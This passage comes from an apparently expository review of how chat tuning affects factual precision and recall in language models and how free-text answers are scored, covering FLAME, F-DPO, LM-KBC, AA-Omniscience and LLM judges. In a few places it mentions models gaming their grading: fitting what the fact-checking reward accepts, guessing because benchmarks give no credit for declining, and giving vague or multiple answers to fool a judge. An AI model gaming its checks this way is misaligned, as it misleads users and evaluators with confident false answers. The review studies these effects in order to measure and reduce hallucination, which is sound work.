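| Human responses, ordinary pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Human responses, factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Human responses, both kinds of pairs | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Model's own factual responses, both kinds of pairs | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

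With factuality pairs alone, the model wrote shorter and more precise biographies but became less helpful. The complete FLAME method, in the last row, produced more true facts than ordinary tuning and 6.5 fewer false ones, with no loss in helpfulness. Its estimated F1@K is also the highest of any version, at 0.60 for K = 32 and 0.44 for K = 64.

Even so, its precision is about five points below that of the base model with five examples. Some of the gain might come from the model learning what the checking program accepts, since the training reward and the final score used the same type of fact-checking model. Lin, Gao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between the reward's ranking of responses by number of errors and the human ranking.

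### BLEU and ROUGE on TruthfulQA

Lin, Gao and colleagues also report BLEU and ROUGE for *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", which some people answer wrongly because of a misconception.

| Llama-2 70B | BLEU | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| After ordinary preference optimisation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
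| After preference optimisation with factuality pairs | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.21 | 1.16 |

After ordinary preference optimisation, BLEU fell by more than nine tenths while ROUGE more than doubled. These can't be ordinary BLEU and ROUGE scores, although the changes look like the expected effect of longer answers, with precision falling and recall rising. A ROUGE of 1.16 is impossible if the maximum is 1. If the maximum is 100, a ROUGE of 0.20 would mean the answers shared almost no words with the references, whereas even random answers to ELI5 questions scored about 16.

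The figures are probably differences between two scores. Each TruthfulQA question has several true and several false reference answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans take the model answer's similarity to the closest true reference and subtract its similarity to the closest false one. Small numbers on a 100-point scale would fit this method, though *FLAME* doesn't explain how they were calculated.

A correct answer can score higher against a false reference than against a true one. Suppose the true reference is "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles a lot", and the false one is "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis". The correct answer "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.22 with the true reference and 0.33 with the false one, because the false one also contains the word "arthritis". Subtracting the false-reference score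 from the true-reference score gives −11 points on the 100-point scale.

Lin, Hilton and Evans used the ROUGE-1 difference to label answers as true or false and compared the labels with human judgements. When they prompted GPT-3 to write long answers, the labels matched the human judgements on 66.6 percent of questions. Labelling every answer false would have matched them on 64.3 percent.

If the *FLAME* figures are differences, BLEU fell by only a third of a point out of 100. That is poor evidence that the answers became less truthful, and the rise in ROUGE is equally poor evidence that they improved. Lin, Gao and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to the longer answers after DPO. Extra words could explain the fall in BLEU, because they lower the similarity to both references and so shrink the difference between the two scores. They would tend to shrink the difference in ROUGE F1 too,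 but not in ROUGE recall. The researchers don't specify which version of ROUGE they used.

### The effect of length alone

Chat tuning changes a model's habits as well as the length of its answers. Zhao and colleagues varied only the length by asking GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words. They checked each fact against Wikipedia and searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support. The results matched human judgments on 89 percent of facts.

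Precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. In descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. If the number of facts is proportional to the number of words, about 89 percent of the facts added between 100 and 500 words were true. For Llama-2, about 30 percent of the facts added at each tuning step were true. The models and fact-checking methods differ, but a gap this large suggests that longer answers reduce precision much less when the model has learned the subject well.

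Min and colleagues had already found that facts later in a biography are less accurate. They suggested that early errors lead to later ones, and that widely known facts, such as nationality and profession, tend to come first. Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They changed a fact in the first sentence of each biography, for example by giving a wrong date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The first sentence's precision fell by 14 points, but precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2 percent, compared with 90.8 percent without the change.
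- **A long preceding text makes the model less accurate.** GPT-4o wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening that first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the precision of the career section by only 0.24 points.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Spreading the same number of words over two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

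Only the third explanation accounts for a noticeable drop. It also fits the difference between famous and obscure people, since the model has fewer reliable facts about someone obscure. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from about 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the least known. But Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and couldn't directly observe which facts it had learned.

A model that writes longer answers isn't necessarily less precise than one that writes shorter ones. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, both based on LLaMA, each had a FActScore of about 40 percent, though Vicuna wrote 46 facts per biography and Alpaca wrote 17. Vicuna also declined 9 percent of the requests, which may have helped its precision.

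### How the reward changes the trade-off

Some trade-off between precision and recall is hard to avoid. If a model states its most reliable facts first, asking it for more will lower its precision. Chat tuning can make this trade-off better or worse, because the reward influences which facts the model adds and when it stops.

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO with accuracy as the only reward. They sampled several answers to each question from a base model and trained it to prefer the more accurate ones. One version measured accuracy with FActScore. The other needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. The table gives the average number of facts per answer for 59 well-known people and 50 medical conditions.

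| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: true | False | Medical answers: true | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO with FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

DPO with FActScore increased the number of true facts and reduced the number of false ones on both tasks. DPO with model confidence reduced the number of true facts as well as false ones. Human checkers confirmed the gain in precision for an older model, Llama-1 7B, whose biographies went from 58 to 85 percent correct. GPT-4 rated most of the new answers as less conversational.

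In these biographies, even Llama-2-Chat does better than the *FLAME* results suggest. It wrote 6.8 more true facts than the fine-tuned model and only 1.2 more false ones, so its precision was also higher. The people were well known and the prompt asked for a short biography, which probably explains much of the difference. The fine-tuned model also isn't an earlier stage of Llama-2-Chat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Meta's preference training. On medical questions, Llama-2-Chat wrote fewer true facts and fewer false ones, and its precision was the same.

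A reward can also include recall. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) counted a response as good if its F1@100 was above 0.75, and a sentence as good if Wikipedia supported all its facts. The method was applied to Gemma-2B, a small model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and the model was asked for as much detail as possible. The number of claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose slightly, from 77.4 to 79.6 percent. About 82 percent of the additional claims were true.

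Huang and Chen's formula for recall counts false claims as well as true ones, which would reward a model for making things up. The mistake seems to be only in the written formula, because the reported scores match the usual one, which counts only true claims. For 66.8 claims at 77.4 percent precision, they report an F1@100 of 0.617. Counting only true claims towards recall gives about 0.62, while counting all claims gives about 0.72.

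Huang and Chen also trained the same model on general preference data without factuality labels. Precision fell from 77.4 to 69.9 percent, while F1@100 rose from 0.62 to 0.69. These figures imply that recall rose from about 0.51 to 0.68, as the claim about chat tuning predicts. When they mixed training examples selected for precision with others selected for recall, they could move the model towards either one by changing the proportions. The trade-off remained, but the full method raised both precision and recall above the original model's.

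More recent work has changed the preference data. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, point out that people may prefer a confident answer that Australia's capital is Sydney to the plain, correct answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each response as factual or not, then swaps the preferred and rejected responses when the preferred one is false and the rejected one is true. It also gives extra weight to pairs in which only one response is true.

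The F-DPO study tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated the factuality of each response from 0 to 10, and responses scoring below 5 counted as hallucinations. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. F-DPO gave a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven and a lower rate than the original model in six. For Qwen2-7B, the rate was 18 percent originally, 24 percent after ordinary DPO and 8 percent after F-DPO.

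The same model labelled the training data and graded the results, though its grades correlated with human grades at 0.8 on a sample. Chaduvula and colleagues also balanced the training data across combinations of true and false responses. Pairs that favour a false response may therefore have been more common than in ordinary preference data, which would make ordinary DPO look worse. Because they rated whole responses instead of counting facts, we can't tell from their results whether F-DPO lowered fact recall.

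They also tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions. Here BLEU and ROUGE measure ordinary overlap with the true reference answers and have a maximum of 1. The last column shows how often the model picked the single correct answer in a multiple-choice version.

| Qwen2.5-14B | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.106 | 0.315 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.142 | 0.363 | 37.1% |
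| Ordinary DPO | 0.105 | 0.318 | 47.2% |
| F-DPO | 0.099 | 0.306 | 58.5% |

F-DPO has the lowest overlap scores and the highest multiple-choice accuracy, while supervised fine-tuning has the reverse. Chaduvula and colleagues attribute F-DPO's low overlap to more cautious and concise answers. Someone choosing a model by BLEU or ROUGE would have picked the one that most often chose a false answer on the multiple-choice questions, though multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure how truthful the written answers were.

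## When chat tuning lowers recall

After chat tuning, Llama-2's biographies contained more true facts and many more false ones. On questions with one short answer, tuning often lowers recall instead. A tuned model may fail to produce a fact that its base version can recall, reach a length limit before giving the answer, or decline to answer.

### Areas of lakes and other places

The clearest closed-book evidence comes from LM-KBC 2026, a contest in which a language model fills in missing facts, such as a lake's area or a country's neighbors. Entrants could use models with up to 32 billion parameters, but no documents, search or further training. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad describe an entry built on the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which they chose because it recalled more than the chat-tuned version.

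Each model was asked for 100 areas, using several wordings such as "The area of X is". For each question, 8 to 12 answers were sampled, and the most frequent one counted as right if it was within 5 percent of the reference. The tuned models got each request twice, once as a chat message and once as the same unfinished sentence that the base models got. The last column shows how often at least one sample was right, with the base model's figure first.

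| Model | Base | Tuned, chat | Tuned, unfinished sentence | Right answer in any sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The tuned Gemma 3 27B did no better with the base model's prompt than with the chat format, so the format doesn't explain its drop in performance. Extra words don't explain it either, because the program scores only the number.

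Gemma 2 27B is the same size and one generation older, but it lost only 0.08, so the loss seems to depend on how developers tuned each model. Khalil and Mourad also asked for seating capacities. Across both kinds of fact, the base version did at least as well as the tuned one in all eight comparisons.

### What repeated sampling separates

A model can miss a question because the right answer never appears in its samples, or because another answer appears more often. For Gemma 3 27B, the right answer appeared for 95 of the 100 areas before tuning and was the most frequent for 88. After tuning, the figures were 69 and 59. The right answer therefore appeared without being the most frequent for 7 areas before tuning and 10 after. Of the net drop of 29 correct answers, 26 came from right answers no longer appearing in the samples, and only 3 from other answers being more frequent.

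Mistral Nemo lost 8 questions. In 3 of them, the correct answer no longer appeared among the samples, and in the other 5 it appeared but was outvoted. A better way of choosing among the samples could recover only those 5.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 "forgot facts it learned", but their test can't show that. An answer a model gives 5 percent of the time has only a 46 percent chance of appearing in 12 samples, so a missing answer may only have become rare. Tuning may also make a model's answers less varied, which gives it fewer chances to come within 5 percent of the right number by luck.

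The test has other limits. Each model's score in the table uses the wording that did best on the same 100 areas, so all the scores are somewhat too high, especially for models whose results vary a lot with the wording. With 100 questions, a loss of 0.08 could be chance, though a loss of 0.29 could not. Both kinds of fact are numbers, so the test provides little evidence about names or places.

### The full contest

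The contest had 475 test items of six kinds, each scored by the F1 between the model's set of answers and the reference set. About a fifth of the items have no correct answer, such as which city a living person died in, and a model gets full marks on these if it gives no answer. The table compares the tuned Gemma 3 27B, prompted as a chat, with the base version.

| Kind of fact | Tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
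| Area | 0.617 | 0.820 |
| Seating capacity | 0.160 | 0.316 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 0.784 | 0.872 |
| City of death | 0.480 | 0.570 |
| Winners of an award | 0.271 | 0.338 |
| Bordering countries | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| All items | 0.568 | 0.684 |

The largest gaps are for areas and capacities. Each has a single number as its answer, so F1 is 0 or 1 and equals recall. For the other kinds, F1 also depends on whether the model adds wrong answers and whether it correctly gives no answer.

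The two systems differ in more than tuning. The base model continued a list of examples 64 to 256 times, and the program kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model was given detailed instructions and examples, and each candidate answer went through a yes-or-no check. Khalil and Mourad then ran the base model's whole system with the tuned models in its place. This lowered the score by 0.085 for both sizes of Gemma 3 and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B. So tuning accounts for roughly three quarters of the 0.116 gap in the table, though it did little or no harm in two of the four models.

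### Base and tuned models with documents

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, found a similar pattern when they gave models Wikipedia passages. They tested base and tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,889 questions from NQ-Open and 11,313 from TriviaQA. The prompt contained one to ten passages and an instruction to extract the answer from them, or to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

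Cuconasu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer, which normally doesn't penalize wordy answers, but they also cut answers off after 15 tokens on NQ-Open and 50 on TriviaQA.

The tuned models ran both with and without a chat template, the markers that show where the instructions and the user's message begin and end. Developers use such a template during tuning and recommend it afterwards, but Falcon's developers did not use a fixed one. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the different numbers of passages.

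| Model | NQ-Open: base | Tuned | Tuned, template | TriviaQA: base | Tuned | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 19.1 | 1.2 | 60.1 | 42.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 18.5 | 17.7 | 57.6 | 20.1 | 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 61.3 | 55.5 | 53.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 20.8 | 18.8 | – | 44.7 | 37.2 | – |

The base version leads everywhere except on NQ-Open with Mistral, where the tuned version without a template is 2.5 points ahead.

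With the template, the tuned models tended to write long answers despite the instruction. Llama 2 began one reply with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which would use up most of a 15-token limit. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2 with its template still averaged only 7 percent on NQ-Open in a second test that allowed 200 tokens. The prompt in that test also included a worked example and asked for a supporting quotation. Without the template, Llama 2 trailed its base version by 3.4 points in the second test, compared with 9.2 points in the first. The base version of Mistral also took the lead on NQ-Open in the second test.

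The tuned models also lost marks by following the instruction to decline. When the prompt had only one passage, it contained the answer to 39 percent of the TriviaQA questions, yet the base Llama 2 answered 56 percent correctly. At least 17 points of its score therefore came from memory, although the prompt told it to use only the passage. The tuned version without a template replied "NO-RES" to 30 percent of the questions whose answer was missing from the passage, while the base version seldom did.

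Cuconasu and colleagues then removed the instruction to decline. On TriviaQA, the tuned Llama 2's score rose from 42.2 to 53.6 percent and the base version's from 60.1 to 61.6, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 8. More than half of the tuned model's apparent loss of recall came from following the instruction to decline.

They also report closed-book results, again as percentages of right answers.

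| Model | NQ-Open: base | Tuned | Tuned, template | TriviaQA: base | Tuned | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.2 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 55.6 | 37.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 54.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.1 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 60.7 | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 15.3 | 12.7 | – | 41.1 | 27.8 | – |

The base version scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, even against the better of the two tuned settings. The exception was Llama 3 on NQ-Open, where tuning raised the score by almost 6 points. The template can also make a large difference. On TriviaQA, the tuned Llama 3 scored 32 points below the base version without the template and 2.5 points below it with the template.

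### Lower word recall without a visible loss of knowledge

Yu and colleagues found that word recall dropped after DPO, but one of their examples suggests that the drop doesn't mean preference training makes a model recall less.

The question was which government department the Met Office, Britain's weather service, joined in July 2011. Before DPO, the model gave the year the Met Office was founded and described its work, but named no department. After DPO, it correctly named the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. Yu and colleagues describe both answers as accurate, although only the second answers the question. They read the answers to all 100 questions and saw no significant improvement after DPO, but they don't report a decline.

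The training may also have gone wrong. The DPO loss measures how poorly the model separates preferred responses from rejected ones, and it starts at about 0.69, before the model has changed. In this run it was 4.95 after 500 steps and later jumped to 33.7. At those values, the model strongly favoured the rejected response in some pairs. The loss eventually fell, but a run this unstable is weak evidence about DPO in general.

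### Wordy answers as a sign of doubt

Zhang and colleagues found lower recall for wordy answers than for concise ones on Qasper and four other question sets. The table shows average word recall for their 14 models, in percent.

| Question set | Concise answers | Wordy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qasper | 62.8 | 42.4 |
| LongBench | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| NarrativeQA | 39.0 | 29.7 |
| Natural Questions, with 30 passages | 54.6 | 45.3 |
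| MMLU, without documents | 65.8 | 53.1 |

Recall was lower for the wordy answers in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. The gap averaged about 12 points across all models and sets, and the largest was Llama-3-70B's 27.61 points on Qasper. MMLU is the closest of the sets to a closed-book test. Its questions are normally multiple-choice, but here the models had to write out an answer, with the options as hints.

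Extra words never lower recall, so these gaps probably understate how much less often the wordy answers were right. But the models probably gave wordy answers to harder questions, so the gaps don't show that length caused the errors.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at why a model writes more when it is unsure. No single first word is then much more likely than the rest, and the model tends to open with something safe, such as part of the question. Forcing it to be brief would remove the opening but wouldn't supply the missing fact. All these comparisons are between answers from the same model, so they don't measure the effect of chat tuning.

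### Declining to answer: an example with 100 questions

At the level of whole questions, a model that sometimes declines to answer can raise its attempted precision (the share of attempted questions it gets right), but this usually lowers its recall. Suppose a model is given 100 questions. Its best guess has a 90 percent chance of being right on 30 of them, 50 percent on another 30, and 10 percent on the remaining 40.

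| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted precision | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 46 | 54 | 0 | 46% | 46% |
| Declines the hardest 40 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 70% | 42% |
| Declines the hardest 70 | 27 | 3 | 70 | 90% | 27% |

A model that declines the hardest 40 questions loses 4 right answers and avoids 36 wrong ones. Declining the next 30 as well loses another 15 right answers and avoids only 15 wrong ones. An F-score that combines the last two columns, as SimpleQA's does, rises from 46 to 52.5 after the first step and falls to 41.5 after the second.

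This only works if the model is more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. If it declined 40 questions at random, it would lose about 18 right answers, and its attempted precision would stay at 46 percent. Declining never increases the number of right answers, so a tuned model that declines when its confidence is low has lower recall than one that guesses, even if both have learned the same facts.

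OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two models that differ in how often they decline to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. Attempted precision was therefore 46 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24 percent for o4-mini, while recall differed by only 2 points. Both models are chat-tuned, so the difference comes from other changes between them.

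Base models can also decline to answer if the prompt includes examples of doing so. For some kinds of fact in LM-KBC, about a third of Khalil and Mourad's prompt examples had "none" as the answer. Their base-model system then gave no answer to 89 percent of the items that had none, but 28 percent of its empty answers were for items that did have an answer.

### Why grading can teach models to guess

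Developers tune models partly to do well on tests, so how tests score "I don't know" can affect how often a tuned model says it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that declining to answer is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while declining scores zero, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday is better than declining.

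They checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, can give some.

Overlap scores encourage guessing even more, because a wrong answer can still share words with the reference, while "I don't know" usually shares none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and taking off points for wrong answers:

Penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

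The expected score of a guess is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which would fit a threshold of two thirds.) In the 100-question example, answering everything would score 46 − 3 × 54, or −116. Declining the hardest 40 would score −12, and declining the hardest 70 would score 18. Ordinary grading reverses the order, with scores of 46, 42 and 27.

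Some errors exist before tuning. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a base model's errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Tuning could remove many of these errors by teaching the model to decline, without adding knowledge. But if developers select models by right-or-wrong scores, tuning will tend to preserve the guesses, so recall stays high and attempted precision stays low. This is closer to the usual claim about chat tuning.

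Kalai and colleagues base this argument on incentives and did not test it by training one model under both kinds of grading. They do reprint a relevant result from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A model with less reliable confidence will withhold more right answers for each wrong one it avoids.

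### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test that penalises wrong answers, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and states that declining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

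The main score runs from −100 to 100:

Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

In the 100-question example, the score would be −8 for answering everything and 24 for either way of declining. The second 30 questions don't change the score because a guess with an even chance of being right is worth zero on average.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. In the example, the rates would be 100, 31 and 4 percent.

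The table shows five results. The wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, as is GPT-5's index.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | First, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | First, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | First, later results | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First, later results | 67% | 24% | 43 |
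| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

In the first results, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first because it made far fewer errors than GPT-5, although it got slightly fewer questions right. Artificial Analysis later reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index with 33. In a later update, GPT-6 Astra scored one point higher on the index than Claude Fable 5.1, although Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

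The newest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest index and the highest accuracy. It gave a partly correct answer or declined to answer on 9 percent of questions, so its attempted precision must be between 79 and 87 percent, depending on how many it declined.

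The hallucination rate can give a very different impression. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to get 21 percent of the questions fully right and answered about 12 percent wrongly, so its rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57 percent. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate, 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Carbon, but the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

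The index has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have put it fourth in 2025. But even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in the company's main index of model ability. Models now lose points for wrong guesses in a general ranking, which is the kind of change Kalai and colleagues called for. If developers respond by tuning models to decline more often, closed-book recall could fall while attempted precision rises.

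### When recall rises and when it falls

The effect of chat tuning on recall depends on the model, the prompt and the level at which researchers measure it.

| Condition | Likely effect of chat tuning on recall |
|---|---|
| The tuned model writes longer answers and the metric gives credit for partial matches | Word recall rises, unless the added words are off the point |
| Training rewards detail on subjects the model has learned well | Fact recall rises |
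| The base model gets examples of the format and the metric requires the whole reference | Recall usually falls slightly |
| The tuned model's answers run into a length limit | Recall falls, sometimes to almost nothing |
| The tuned model declines when unsure | The share answered correctly falls and attempted precision usually rises |
| Tuning makes right answers rarer in the model's output | Recall falls, by very different amounts in different models |

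Evaluators can test for some of these causes by changing only the prompt or the length limit. Removing the instruction to decline recovered much of Llama 2's loss on TriviaQA. Gemma 3's loss on areas remained when the tuned model got the base model's prompt, so it is the best evidence that tuning itself can make facts harder to recall.

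## How to score free-text answers fairly

A fair scoring method gives credit for a correct answer in any wording and no credit for a wrong one, however many words it shares with the reference. Evaluators can come closer to this by improving string matching or by using a model to compare meanings. Every method still makes some errors, so people need to check a sample of the answers.

### Repairs to string matching

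The simplest fix is to extract the short answer from the reply before comparing it with the reference. Extracting "London, England" from "One Direction are from London, England" raises word F1 from 0.50 to 1. But an extractor that ignores negation would take the same two words from "One Direction are not from London, England", and that reply would score 1 too. The extractor also shouldn't have access to the reference, because it could then pick the matching name from a reply that lists several.

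*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses rules to extract final answers only for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If the rules find no clear answer, or find conflicting ones, LLM judges decide. The judges also grade all free-text answers, since string matching is often too brittle for free text.

Extracting the answer removes extra words, but "Jicheng" still won't match "Peking", though both are names for the same city. Storing several references helps if they include the name used in the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses an LLM judge for NQ-Open and gives it only one reference per question, since the judge can recognise equivalent answers. This works for different names for the same thing. It is riskier when a question has several different right answers, because a judge given only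 "Paul McCartney" as the reference may reject "Ringo Starr".

Word recall ignores extra words and matches human judgments better than F1 does, but a model can raise its recall by writing more. Limiting the scored length, for example to the first 30 words, removes much of that incentive. The prompt should state the limit so that the model can put the answer first, and the evaluator should report how many replies exceeded it. Even within 30 words, a reply can get a recall of 1 by listing four candidates that include the right answer, or by denying the right answer.

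### Embedding scores and trained classifiers

Embedding scores such as BERTScore give credit for synonyms, but they can rate "Monday" and "Tuesday" as close. A trained equivalence classifier such as BEM takes the question, the reference and the answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to mean the same as the reference. It takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but in the 2023 test on NQ-Open it still rejected 44 percent of the correct answers that exact match had missed.

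*The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) compares embedding and overlap scores with human ratings of answers in Portuguese. Four chat models answered 50 questions about the ocean and the Brazilian coast. Each model was told to reply in one short sentence and was given a supporting text, so the test was not closed-book. Three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5. GPT-4o also rated the answers. It was given the supporting text but not the reference answer.

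| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore F1 | People: correctness | People: completeness | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-3 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 4.74 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.50 | 0.80 | 4.71 | 4.37 | 4.94 | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.79 | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.98 | 3.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.81 | 4.57 | 3.95 | 4.96 | 3.90 |

Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, often wrote more than the instruction allowed. People ranked it first of four models, but it scored lowest on ROUGE-1 and BERTScore. GPT-4o scored highest on both metrics, although people ranked its answers last on completeness. When used as a judge, GPT-4o ranked the four models on completeness in the same order as people did.

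On individual answers, the correlations of BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore with human correctness ratings were between −0.04 and 0.07. The judge's correlations with human ratings were 0.15 for correctness and 0.38 for completeness.

These correlations probably make the metrics look worse than they are. The average correctness rating was 4.6 out of 5, so there were few mistakes to detect, and the raters agreed only slightly to moderately. With 200 answers, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14. The study provides stronger evidence that overlap scores penalise detail readers like than that they fail to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

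One example shows an outright failure. Asked where a particular oil well was, a model replied that the text didn't specify. The reference answer was Mossoró, in Brazil. BERTScore gave the reply about 0.59, and GPT-4o gave it full marks on every quality.

### LLM judges that grade into three classes

For short factual questions, the usual judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". *Cortex* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it gives the same information as the reference and adds nothing that contradicts it. An answer is incorrect if it is wrong or incomplete, or if it adds a false claim. It is not attempted if it is a refusal or is too vague to make a claim.

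The rule about false claims matters most for wordy models, since a reply can name the right city and then add a false claim about it. But *Cortex* grades an extracted answer, so a false claim elsewhere in the reply may never reach the judge.

The judge in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* is instructed to accept misspelt names and to mark a wrong answer incorrect even if it is hedged. If the judge fails to return a valid grade, the program records "not attempted", which could make a model look more cautious than it is.

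To find replies that confuse a judge, Haas and colleagues had it grade each reply ten times with a high level of randomness, then read the replies on which the grades varied most. Four kinds stood out:

- The reply is right but adds information or corrects an assumption in the question.
- The reply gives an approximate number, such as 180 stars an hour where the reference is 200.
- The reply states that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.
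- The reply avoids committing itself, for example by saying that a character worked somewhere for "a very long time" when the question asked for the number of years.

Evaluators should decide how to grade such replies before they see the results. The last two kinds affect whether a model appears to make errors or to decline.

### Why the judge needs the reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares judges with and without a reference answer. On mathematics questions, the study measured their agreement with a rule-based checker on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference, so a small model given the answer can judge more accurately than a very large one without it.

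Two people graded answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult sets that are normally multiple-choice. Recent large judge models given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. When frontier judge models didn't have the reference answer, more than 80 percent of their errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. They also didn't test models that deliberately give vague or multiple answers so that the judge will mark them correct.

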